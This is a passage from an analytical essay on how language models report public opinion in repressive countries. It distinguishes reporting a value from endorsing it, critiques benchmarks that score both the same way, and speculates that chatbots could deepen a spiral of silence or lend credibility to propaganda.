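The rule lowers both the liberal answer in the freer country and the conservative answer in the restrictive one. With 2,000 respondents for each list, the margin of error for F is roughly 12 points, so chance could explain the 7 points but not the 30. Correcting for the placebo also widens the range for private support in the restrictive country to between about 33 and 57 per cent.

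The developer should choose which questions to test before seeing the answers, since otherwise he could test only the questions whose answers he disliked. In countries where nobody can run a test, keeping the reported figures unchanged would reward governments for banning research. It would be fairer to label those figures as what people say and to give a wider range of uncertainty where people face heavier penalties for what they say, including for unpopular opinions in democracies. The rule might still lower the figures for official-sounding answers more often in dictatorships, but only where the penalties and tests supported it.

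### Reporting an opinion and endorsing it

A model does not have to adopt an opinion in order to describe it. The user could get several different statements in reply to her question, and each needs its own evidence:

| Statement in the reply | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The law requires a guardian's permission. | The text of the law |
| About 75 per cent of adults tell interviewers that women should need it. | An ordinary survey |
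| Between a third and just over half seem to agree in private. | A survey that protects answers |
| People think that most of their neighbours agree. | A survey about other people's opinions |
| Women should need permission. | A moral argument |

The second statement is true even if many respondents lied, because it describes only what they told interviewers. It becomes false if the model shortens it to "most people here believe". The last statement does not follow from any of the others.

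Perceived opinion, in the fourth row, is worth reporting separately because people act on it. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) suggests that models can estimate perceived opinion on at least one subject.

Researchers often score models without distinguishing between reporting a value and endorsing it. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 864 questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. It posed each question in three ways: without mentioning a nationality, asking the model to imagine being a particular nationality, and asking how an average person of that nationality would respond. Only the last version clearly requests a report, but all three were scored by their distance from the average survey answer. A model that says Egyptians disapprove of something can therefore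 get the same score as a model that expresses disapproval itself. If a developer trained a model to improve that score, a model that had accurately reported a country's values could begin to advocate them.

Fitting a model to a distribution also causes confusion between simulating survey respondents and giving advice. A model that matched the survey exactly would tell three users in four that women should need permission and tell the fourth that they should not. This would simulate the respondents correctly, but it would be arbitrary as advice, since the same woman could ask again and get the opposite answer.

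*NORMCRAFT* (2026), which trains models to generate cultural norms, recommends presenting these norms as expectations that hold in some contexts, not as obligations. It also recommends letting users explain their circumstances, dispute a norm and decline advice based on it. That would suit the user in the invented country, who may want to know what her neighbours expect because she disagrees with them.

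A model that reports people's values still has to make some choices about values itself. If she asks for help writing to her father, the model has to choose whether to help her request permission, help her argue against the rule, or refuse to help. The order in which it presents facts can also favour one side. Telling her that half the country privately agrees with her could do harm if she concluded that it was safe to say so in public, so the model should make clear that people who agree with her in private might not defend her.

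### How a model could affect the opinion it reports

A widely used model that presents what people say in public as what they really think might help keep dissent hidden. This is an inference from separate pieces of evidence, none of which tests the whole process.

*Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information* (2026) describes the spiral of silence, the theory that people check the prevailing opinion before they speak because they fear isolation. Those who stay silent make their own view look rarer, which discourages others who share it. Kuran's thresholds work similarly, since each person speaks out only after enough others have.

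In one of Kuran's imaginary societies of ten, a lone dissenter makes up 10 per cent of the public. That is enough for a second person to join, and others follow until opposition reaches 90 per cent. Suppose instead that everyone learns about public opinion from a chatbot that gives only the majority's answer. Because the chatbot leaves out the dissenter, the second person hears of no opposition and stays quiet, and so do the seven who would have followed her, even though the chatbot described the majority correctly.

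A model that repeats publicly voiced support for a government could also make that support more convincing. The schoolteacher knows that her colleagues have reasons to pretend, so she can discount their praise for the government. She may trust the same praise more when it comes from a chatbot that seems to have no stake in the matter. Users who post the model's answers online would add to the apparent support. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, reports a similar concern from Waight and colleagues, who argue that models separate opinions from their source and make state-written text look objective. They also fear that this gives governments another reason to fill the web with such text.

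Evidence supports some of the individual steps. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), conversations with six language models shifted participants' beliefs on a broad range of topics, with no significant overall difference between the models. But the experiment measured people's own beliefs, whereas the argument here depends on what they think others believe. Studies in Saudi Arabia and Russia found that people change what they do or say when they learn about others' opinions, but participants learned this from researchers, not a chatbot.

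Simulations with language models are weaker evidence. *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that majority opinions came to dominate among models that had personas and could see earlier opinions. Because language models don't face social isolation, this shows that text alone can produce the pattern, not that people would respond to a chatbot in the same way. The finding could matter more directly if language models wrote much of what people read online.

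A chatbot could also have the opposite effect, as the Saudi husbands' response to accurate figures suggests. If it reported the results of anonymous surveys, it could correct millions of people's mistaken guesses about their neighbours' views, which would give a repressive government a reason to forbid it. Users might also ignore what it tells them, particularly if they think the government controls it.

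Researchers could test the idea by adapting the Saudi experiment. They could randomly assign people to a chatbot that presents openly voiced support as what people believe, one that labels it as what people say, or one that also gives an estimate from protected answers. They would then ask participants to guess their neighbours' views and see whether participants were willing to state their own. If the first chatbot raised guesses of support and made dissenters quieter, that would show the feedback occurs, at least for individuals. Such a test would be safest where dissenters risk only social disapproval, so the effect under severe repression would remain uncertain.
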